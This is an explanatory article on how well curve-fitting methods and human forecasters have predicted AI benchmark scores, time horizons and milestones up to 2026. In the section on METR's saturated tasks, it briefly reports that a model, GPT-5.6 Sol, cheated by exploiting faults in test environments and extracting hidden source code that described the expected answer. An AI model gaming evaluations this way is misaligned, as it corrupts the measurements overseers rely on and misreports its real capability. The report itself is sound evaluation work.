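Outsiders can see each model's release date and public test scores, and they can sometimes estimate its training compute. They can fit curves to these figures to project the best models' scores some months ahead. When applied to past data, the better methods have typically missed by 6 to 10 percentage points. These methods do worst on tests that current models can barely begin, and they cannot forecast abilities that nobody has tested.

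### From a date to a score

The direct route goes from a model's release date straight to its score, again with an S-shaped curve:

*S*(*t*) = σ(*at* + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*))

Here *t* is the release date, and *a* and *b* are constants that the forecaster fits to the best scores so far. The function σ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A forecaster with compute estimates can replace the date with the logarithm of compute.

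The two-step route puts a measure of general ability, *G*, between the date and the score:

*G*(*t*) = *ct* + *d*

*S* = σ(*mG* + *n*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *G* is 1,200 for today's best model and rises by 100 a year, and that *m* is 0.01 and *n* is −13 for some benchmark. Today's best model then scores σ(−1), or 27%, and the predicted scores for the next three years are 50%, 73% and 88%. Ability rises by the same amount each year, but the score rises by 23 percentage points, then 23, then 15.

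Substituting the first formula into the second gives an S-shaped curve in *t*, the same form the direct route uses. But the two-step route can use more data. The forecaster can fit the trend in *G* to every leading model, including those that nobody ran on the benchmark, and can fit the S-curve to weak models as well as leading ones.

Neither route works well before scores start to climb steeply. Suppose the best model got 1 question right out of 100 last year and 2 right this year. An S-curve through those points reaches 50% in about five and a half years. If the newer model had got one more question right by luck, the curve would reach 50% in about three years. Luck matters much less in the middle of the range. If the two scores were 40 and 50, one more right answer would move the predicted date of a 90% score by only about seven months. This is because the curve depends on the odds of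 a right answer, and one more right answer multiplies those odds by 1.5 when the score is 2 but by only 1.04 when it is 50.

### An outsider's forecast of GPT-4

Stephen McAleese published a forecast of GPT-4 in February 2023, a month before OpenAI released it. He guessed that training would take about 5.6 × 10²⁴ operations, used published scaling laws to convert that into a loss of 1.87, and drew a line through earlier models' losses and MMLU scores to predict that GPT-4 would score 79.4% on MMLU. It scored 86.4%.

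In a retrospective after the release, McAleese put the error at 8.1% of the true score and called the prediction fairly accurate. A commenter objected that he should have compared wrong answers. McAleese had expected GPT-4 to get 20.6% of the questions wrong and it got 13.6% wrong, so he had predicted about 50% more mistakes than it made. The commenter's measure is more informative near the top of a scale, where models differ only in the few mistakes they still make. McAleese's forecast was off by 7 percentage points, while a forecast that GPT-4 would only match the previous record of 75.2% would have been off by 11.

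Part of the error may come from his compute estimate. Epoch AI later put GPT-4's compute at about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times his guess. But OpenAI published GPT-4's loss only on its own code, so outsiders can't tell how much of the error came from the compute estimate and how much from the line relating loss to score.

His other predictions were mixed. He expected a model that handled only text, but GPT-4 also accepts images. He expected it to take in about 8,000 tokens at once. One version did, and another took in about 32,000. He also predicted that people would do no better than chance at telling its writing from a human's, but he found no measurement that tested this.

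One forecast of one model is too little evidence to judge a method. David Owen tested a similar method on past data in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). He collected results for 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute, then hid the results of the largest models and predicted them from the rest. For overall scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied language tasks, the average error was 6 points when he extrapolated over a tenfold increase in compute, and it grew as he extrapolated further. The Apple researchers, who extrapolated less far and trained all their models with one recipe, had much smaller errors.

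Owen also found scores on individual tasks harder to predict than overall scores. Errors were below 10% on more than half of the tasks but far larger on a minority, especially multiple-choice tasks.

### One number for general ability

Outsiders have trouble predicting ability from compute, because different developers get different amounts of ability from the same compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided this problem by measuring ability from test scores. They applied principal component analysis to the standard benchmark scores of 77 models from 21 families. This technique finds the weighted average of the scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second average that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component, PC-1, accounted for nearly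 80% of the variation, and the first three for about 97%.

Within a family, PC-1 rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. Families needed different amounts of compute to reach a given PC-1, but models with the same PC-1 did about equally well on harder tests, regardless of family. Ruan and colleagues could therefore fit one S-curve to models from many developers. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted GPT-4's scores on tests where a model acts as an agent, taking many steps with tools.

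This is an impressive result, but it predicts scores on a hard test from scores on easy ones, so GPT-4 had to exist and take the easy tests first. Forecasting a model that nobody outside the laboratory has seen also requires predicting its PC-1.

### Six methods on the same data

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) added that missing step and compared six forecasting methods on the same data. Each method started from either release date or compute, and predicted the benchmark score either directly or through one of two ability measures. The measures were PC-1 and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two models and choose the better one. As in chess, a model's rating depends on which models it beats.

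They used 38 models with scores on six benchmarks, covering instruction-following, mathematics, science and reasoning. They sorted the models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and finally to the first three to predict the fourth. They counted errors only for frontier models, meaning those that scored higher than every earlier model. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points.

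| Ability measure in between | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicts scores well here, though it doesn't cause them, because it tracks both growing compute and better training methods. Compute alone leaves out the better methods. But date works only for leading models. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all the models, strong and weak, date gave the largest error of any measure, 14.6 points.

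The differences between the best routes may be due to luck, since each group contained few frontier models and some test periods lasted only two months. Although the route from date to Elo to benchmark came second, Pimpale and colleagues chose it because almost every leading model has an Elo rating, while many lack the scores needed for PC-1.

They then forecast three agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (40 hacking exercises from competitions) and RE-Bench (research engineering in machine learning, where a score of 1 matches a human expert). For the low-elicitation forecast, they ran 17 models on the first two benchmarks with the same simple scaffold, which gave each model a command line, Python and a file editor. The high-elicitation forecast also used the best results on public leaderboards. A model's score can differ greatly between the simple scaffold and the leaderboard, as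 Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did on SWE-bench Verified.

| Benchmark | January 2026, low elicitation | January 2026, high elicitation | Date of a 90% score, high elicitation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | no forecast |

With low elicitation, the forecast date for reaching a score of 1 on RE-Bench was around December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to rule out much.

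The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. The record was about 75% in August 2025, according to a comment in *tdko's Shortform*, by tdo (2025), and Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. The miss of about 6 points is smaller than the method's typical error in the backtest. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might instead be too low, because they didn't account for new models that reason at length before answering. One possible explanation for the overestimate is that their curve levels off at 100%, while the highest score a model can legitimately reach is lower if some of the test's problems are faulty.

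The forecast for Cybench was too low. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April 2026, had essentially reached the top of the scale. April 2026 was about eight months before the forecast's central date for reaching 90%, and at the very start of the 95% interval. Pimpale and colleagues had noted that few people had yet worked on getting good Cybench scores out of models, so they had little high-elicitation data.

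Nobody can check the low-elicitation forecasts against a leaderboard, because checking them requires running the newer models with the same simple scaffold and the same limits of 50 messages and 2 million tokens.

### Epoch's combined index

PC-1 stops being useful once models reach the top of the tests it averages, and an Elo rating has meaning only relative to the other models in the pool. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with both problems by fitting many benchmarks at once. It gives each model an ability *G*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *k*, choosing the numbers that best reproduce all the known scores through the formula

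*S* = σ(*k*(*G* − *D*))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests, and Epoch can add harder benchmarks as models near the maximum score on the old ones. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the overall index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering tests alone, Fable 5.1 leads with 167 to Astra's 164. So a good forecast of the overall index can still be wrong about which model leads in a particular field.

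Epoch AI used a cybersecurity version of the index to check Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview was a leap in hacking ability. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a known software flaw, and drew a straight line through the scores of the leading models since early 2025. The trend would have taken about seven more months to reach Mythos Preview's score, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

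So an outsider who extended the trend in March would have underestimated the next model. They could not have forecast this exact result, however, because much of the jump appeared on tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which came out only after people had begun comparing the two models. Both models scored near the top on the older tests, so the gap between them was hard to see. Some of the early comparisons also used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5.

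Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to any claim about the size of such a leap. No scale of AI ability has equal units, as degrees Celsius are, so nobody can say that a step from 150 to 160 is as large as one from 160 to 170. Expressing the gap in months helps, because months are equal, but the months are calculated from a straight line on the index. Stretching the upper part of the scale would bend that line and change the gap. The ranking of the models would stay the same, and Mythos Preview would still beat the trend unless the stretching was severe, but the figure of seven is less certain.

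### Measuring tasks by human working time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to interpret. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would, so the horizon does not measure how long the model works.

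METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the human time. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that can be written as

*P*(*h*) = σ(*k*(log₂ *H* − log₂ *h*))

*P* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *h* hours, *H* is the model's horizon, and *k* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and, as tdo notes, an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A curve through those two points gives it about a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

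A 50% chance of success at a given task length can be an average over tasks with very different success rates. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Like a benchmark average, the horizon doesn't identify which tasks a model will fail.

To forecast, an outsider assumes that the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate:

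*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*)

*H*₀ is the horizon today and *D* is the doubling time. METR chose this exponential form because it fitted the models of 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The forecast is very sensitive to *D*. If the horizon doubles every 7 months, the original estimate, a five-hour horizon grows to 16 hours in a year. If it doubles every 3.5 months, the more recent rate according to the post *METR Time Horizons*, it grows to 54 hours.

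*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how this uncertainty affected a real forecast. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that progress had sped up, so her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, decided that her median was much too low and raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours.

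In November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it matches Cotra's original 80th percentile. The January median was too low, but the March correction seems to have gone too far. The comparison is loose because METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime.

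### When models outgrow the tasks

METR had to change its tasks because the best models were solving most of them. It had already enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 (METR, 2026), but within weeks it described the larger set as nearly saturated. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the set's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once. With so few failures on long tasks, the data barely limit how high the model's time horizon might be, and the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR, quoted in Understanding AI, warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy". In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

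A model's measured horizon also depends on the choice of curve. In a March 2026 note, METR calculated that reasonable alternatives would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June, also depended heavily on how METR detected and counted runs in which the model cheated. The model exploited faults in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

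The trend is more robust than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A forecaster can tolerate an error of that size. It equals 1.2 doublings, so if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the recent rate that Faisal reports, the date at which models reach a given horizon moves by a little over four months.

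METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling time measured over the easier range may not hold over the harder one.

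*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, extended the measurement with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The exponential trend continued on tasks that a program can check, but models did worse where success depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

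Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolated horizons badly overstate what models can do at work. Naam estimated horizons for particular models from their ECI scores and compared them with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs on internal research tasks. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because they depend on converting one index to another, and because some of the tasks that employees give an AI may be impossible. But METR also expects a gap, because its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. An accurate horizon forecast can therefore still be a poor guide to when a company can give an AI a week of ordinary work.

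### Abilities that nobody measures yet

All these methods depend on existing scores. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that this makes them miss the most important changes. He reproduces a table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, from a 2016 article on what AI could and couldn't do, that doesn't include question answering, programming, mathematics or image generation. A forecaster who carefully extended the trends in that table to 2025 would have predicted better versions of the 2016 systems and missed the abilities that people came to care about most. Erdil writes that economists made similar mistakes when they assumed that computers would do only what programmers could spell out as rules, and later that AI would mainly make predictions cheaper.

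The debate over Mythos Preview shows that the problem remains. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin points out that people mainly feared the model's ability to find serious unknown flaws in important software. No good benchmark exists for this ability, so Epoch AI had to look for indirect evidence. At 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search had also risen sharply, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Without earlier scores for this ability, nobody could say how far ahead of trend the model was.

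For tasks that AI can't yet do, Erdil proposes starting from the human brain, which can learn any task people can do with perhaps 10²⁴ operations over the first 30 years of life. Developers already use more computation than that, so they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil takes 10⁴⁵ operations as an upper limit on the computation needed to find one, because evolution can't have used more. He assumes that the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range between what developers have used so far and that limit. If they have used 10³⁰ operations, 15 such ranges remain. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of them, giving a 20% chance of success, which he halves to allow for errors in the model. He expects the true probability to be significantly higher than 10%, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

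This estimate accounts for abilities that no current model has, but it is much harder to check than a curve because it gives one probability for one distant event, with no earlier cases to backtest it on. Nor can a forecaster use it to predict whether next spring's model will be able to find flaws in curl. Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that models can already do at some minimal level, and he criticizes its use for forecasts more than a few years ahead.

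Forecasters who extrapolate can also reply that their method applies to new tests. If one component explains nearly 80% of the differences between models, a new test will probably follow general ability too, and a few scores on it may be enough to place it on the existing trend. METR and Epoch AI extend their scales this way whenever they add harder tasks. The method works once some models get some of the new tasks right. It does not help with METR's evaluation-design task, where every model scores zero, because those scores are compatible with success next year or in ten years.

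Even a high rank on a general index may reveal little about how a model will perform on a new kind of task. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

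## How accurate have human forecasters been?

Human forecasters can use information that a fitted curve leaves out, such as news of a new training method or a guess about how much a company will spend. Since 2021, several groups have recorded forecasts of AI progress, and most were too low. The errors were very large in 2022, smaller in 2025 and large again in 2026, especially in mathematics.

### The contest of 2021

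In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Entrants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MMLU and MATH, a set of problems from high school mathematics contests that requires the model to produce an answer instead of choosing one. At the time, the best model solved 6.9% of the MATH problems. In their account of the contest in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper note that MATH's creators had found that accuracy rose only very slowly with model size.

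The entrants forecast scores of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU for June 2022, nine to eleven months ahead. The actual scores were 50.3% and 68%. In his review of the first year, *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), Steinhardt found that both were in the far upper tail of the forecasters' probability distributions. On the other two benchmarks, which tested image and video recognition, the results fell within the range that forecasters had considered possible.

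The MATH result came out on the day the question closed. If it had come out a day later, the record at closing would still have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have been 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low. Bad timing doesn't explain the whole miss, though. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong track record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH record for 2026, and the 50.3% reached in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

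Hypermind's software limited how widely entrants could spread their probability, which explains their error on MMLU better than their error on MATH. Eli Lifland, one of the entrants, thought there was about a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result without this limit. He thought the MATH result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile anyway.

Steinhardt had thought the crowd's MATH forecasts too aggressive, and he suspected that most machine learning researchers would have predicted even lower scores. Nobody had recorded their forecasts, so he could not check. A commenter on his review pointed out that forecasters could have taken some warning from earlier benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication. This is a single example chosen in hindsight,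 but it suggests that a very low score on a new test justifies a wide interval rather than a low forecast with a narrow one.

Some forecasts were more accurate in the second year. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The records in June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions, so his forecast was slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU. The combined forecast on Metaculus was slightly better than his. The MATH result fell within the range that Hypermind's forecasters gave, but the MMLU result was again far above their range. Their median forecast for MMLU in the summer of 2022 was about 72.5%, lower than the score Steinhardt expected from simply combining the strengths of two models that already existed.

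Steinhardt's reasoning was less accurate than his numerical forecasts. He listed most of the sources of improvement on MATH but forgot that developers would also train larger models on more data.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity and try to persuade each other. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published by the institute, reports that 38 of the questions had answers by mid-2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives each group's average probabilities for four AI results that later occurred.

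| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these had been four yes/no questions, the superforecasters' Brier score would have been 0.82 and the experts' 0.58, against 0.25 for someone who answered 50% every time. Those scores make both groups look worse than they were, because all four results depend on one trend, language models getting better at reasoning.

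Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy further. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median forecast did not beat the trend rule either, and there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

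The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change works well for such questions but very badly for MATH, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is best for AI benchmarks. The participants were also not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air per year by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

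Persuasion did not necessarily make forecasts more accurate either. Both groups predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million. A reader of the tournament data found that the experts had started with much higher estimates and lowered them after discussion. In 2023, Cotra thought a run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025.

Expert surveys from the same period show a similar error. In mid-2022, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. They thought it would be years before AI could write an essay for a high school history class, or answer factual questions better than an expert when the answers are easy to look up. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months.

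### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025 in a survey by the website AI Digest. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior and unusually convinced that AI would progress quickly. Most had heard of the survey from AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Of the 73% with some professional or academic experience in AI, four in five had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

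The survey covered five benchmarks, including OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, and FrontierMath, which has very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, and this raised several of the starting scores.

| Benchmark | Record at the time (after o3) | Median forecast | Result |
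|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percent, the median forecast was off by 10 points on average. A forecast of no change would have been off by 30, even if it started from the scores after o3. Most of the crowd's advantage came from Cybench and OSWorld. On SWE-bench Verified, the crowd missed by 7 points, while repeating o3's 71.7% would have missed by 9.

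The crowd's forecasts are better compared with the curves that Pimpale and colleagues fitted to public scores. For January 2026, those curves gave 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench, almost the same as the crowd's 88% and 62%. Both sets of forecasts were therefore wrong in the same direction, and by about the same amount, on each benchmark.

Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents had written and suggested two causes for the crowd's large error on Cybench. Some respondents called the benchmark hard without extending its trend. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores because the scores would attract scrutiny. Extending the trend, at least with this method, would have gained only 4 of the missing 20 points, so the first cause can't explain much of the error.

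The most accurate individuals also made errors. Cotra, who came third, registered her forecasts about a week before the o3 announcement. In her review for Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

Respondents did worse on questions about AI's effects. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Their median probabilities that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, no better than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to prove much, and the outcomes depended on OpenAI's judgment as well as on its models.

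The forecast for weapons was the worst of the three. Many respondents argued that models would not invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI's reviewer knows of no case where one has. But the rating could also rise if a model gave meaningful help to people with only basic training, and respondents underestimated how soon that would happen. A 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, found the same error among biologists and superforecasters, who misjudged when models would match virologists and greatly underestimated how much help models could give.

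### AI 2027

At least one forecast was too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, describes month by month how AI might come to automate its own development, with enough numbers to check against events. The project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted.

The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified. The scenario predicted that the record would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The record was still 80.9% at the end of the year. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year compared with $18 billion in the scenario.

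The 65% figure comes from averaging within each category of prediction and then across categories. A plain average over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, because seven of them concern computing power, which grew mostly as predicted. The result for the time horizon on coding tasks is even more ambiguous. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central projection from the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had originally published, which contained an error. Both figures are reasonable measures of the forecasters' accuracy, since the first tests their model and the second tests the forecast that readers saw.

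By November 2026 the same group thought reality was ahead of the scenario on one important measure, how much AI was speeding up progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, started from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario did not reach until five months later. This is much weaker evidence than a benchmark score, since METR would not have been surprised by a true rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Still, less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given such a speed-up a probability below 4%.

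### Forecasts for 2026 and beyond

Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has polled the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters. Few of the panel's questions have closed, but actual results have already exceeded several of its forecasts.

One forecast concerned the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the record to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon afterwards OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The test was very small, however. A reader pointed out that it had 15 problems and that the four best earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three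 different problems. The experts' 14% forecast for 2026 amounted to two problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, so three more correct answers were enough to reach the score forecast for 2030 about five years early.

The panel's forecasts for FrontierMath were too low by a wider margin. Todd (2026), a panel member, reviews his own forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025 he expected the record score to be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most other members expected. The record was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026.

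In the panel's spring 2026 survey, the median forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon for the end of the year were between 3 and 3.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. The model had therefore reached the public's median forecast for the end of December more than seven months early.

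The largest error was about unsolved mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Todd had done little better, giving such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had assumed there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new.

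Cotra's forecasts for 2026 were closer, although mathematics surprised her as well. Besides the time horizons discussed earlier, she predicted that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 154 to 169 during the year, roughly in line with its trend of 15.5 points a year. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 fits that trend well. She expected an index score of 169 to correspond to about 80% on FrontierMath, but the FrontierMath record passed that level while the best index score was still below 169. A forecaster can be right about general ability and still predict too low a score on a particular test.

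*Hurtling through 2026* scores her ten predictions about individual tasks as they stood on 13 August. AI systems had already managed two of the five tasks to which she gave an 80% chance: playing Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old, and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematical olympiad. They had probably managed a third, making a simple visual novel from a one-paragraph prompt. Of the five tasks to which she gave a 20% chance, they seemed to have managed only publishable research in mathematics or theoretical computer science, and people doubted that they could write up the paper without help. They were still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, she judged that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She also noted that she had picked tasks that are easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

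In a new survey that closed on 25 January 2026, AI Digest and the AI Futures Project asked forecasters about benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research. The results will show whether the crowd can repeat its 2025 accuracy, but the forecasts can't be scored until the outcomes on 31 December 2026 are known.

### Why did the 2025 forecasts do better?

The record contradicts the most obvious explanation, a short horizon. Entrants in the 2021 contest were forecasting less than a year ahead, and their MATH forecast was off by 38 points, while respondents to the 2025 survey were forecasting about a year ahead. Horizon may explain some of the errors in the 2022 tournament, where participants had to forecast the 2024 records and an olympiad result that came almost three years later.

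Forecasting after o3 was announced clearly helped. Of the 413 entrants on the 2025 leaderboard, 138 forecast before the announcement and 275 after it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came 41st overall and 8th among those who forecast before it, so the top 41 contained 8 of the 138 early forecasters (6%) and 33 of the 275 later ones (12%). The later group was therefore about twice as likely to place in the top 41.

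But the o3 announcement also misled forecasters. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high after it. The combined median of 40% was almost exactly right because these errors offset each other, so the survey would have looked less accurate if it had closed before the announcement or opened after it.

The choice of respondents probably mattered too. In August 2025, most LEAP panelists expected a score below 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI Digest's respondents, with several months' less information, had predicted 40% by the end of 2025. The two questions may have differed in which results they counted, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. People who follow an AI newsletter and expect rapid progress were closer to the truth in this period. That doesn't make them better forecasters in general. The same outlook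 produced forecasts that were too high on SWE-bench Verified, and it would have done so elsewhere if progress had slowed.

Survey respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but their forecasts were no more accurate. Their average score on the benchmark questions was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the later group (higher is better). The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

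Better trend data explain part of the improvement. In 2021 forecasters had MATH results from only a couple of models, all near the bottom of the scale, where a curve is least informative. Todd says he made a related mistake in early 2025, when he didn't fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. The faster progress seen since 2024 continued, but he couldn't tell at the time whether it would, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one.

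However, the crowd forecast FrontierMath more accurately than SWE-bench Verified, a much more familiar test with more past data. FrontierMath was less than two months old when the survey began, and the record score on it rose from 2% to 24% while the survey was open. With only five benchmarks in a single year, luck must be part of the explanation.

### Were the intervals wide enough?

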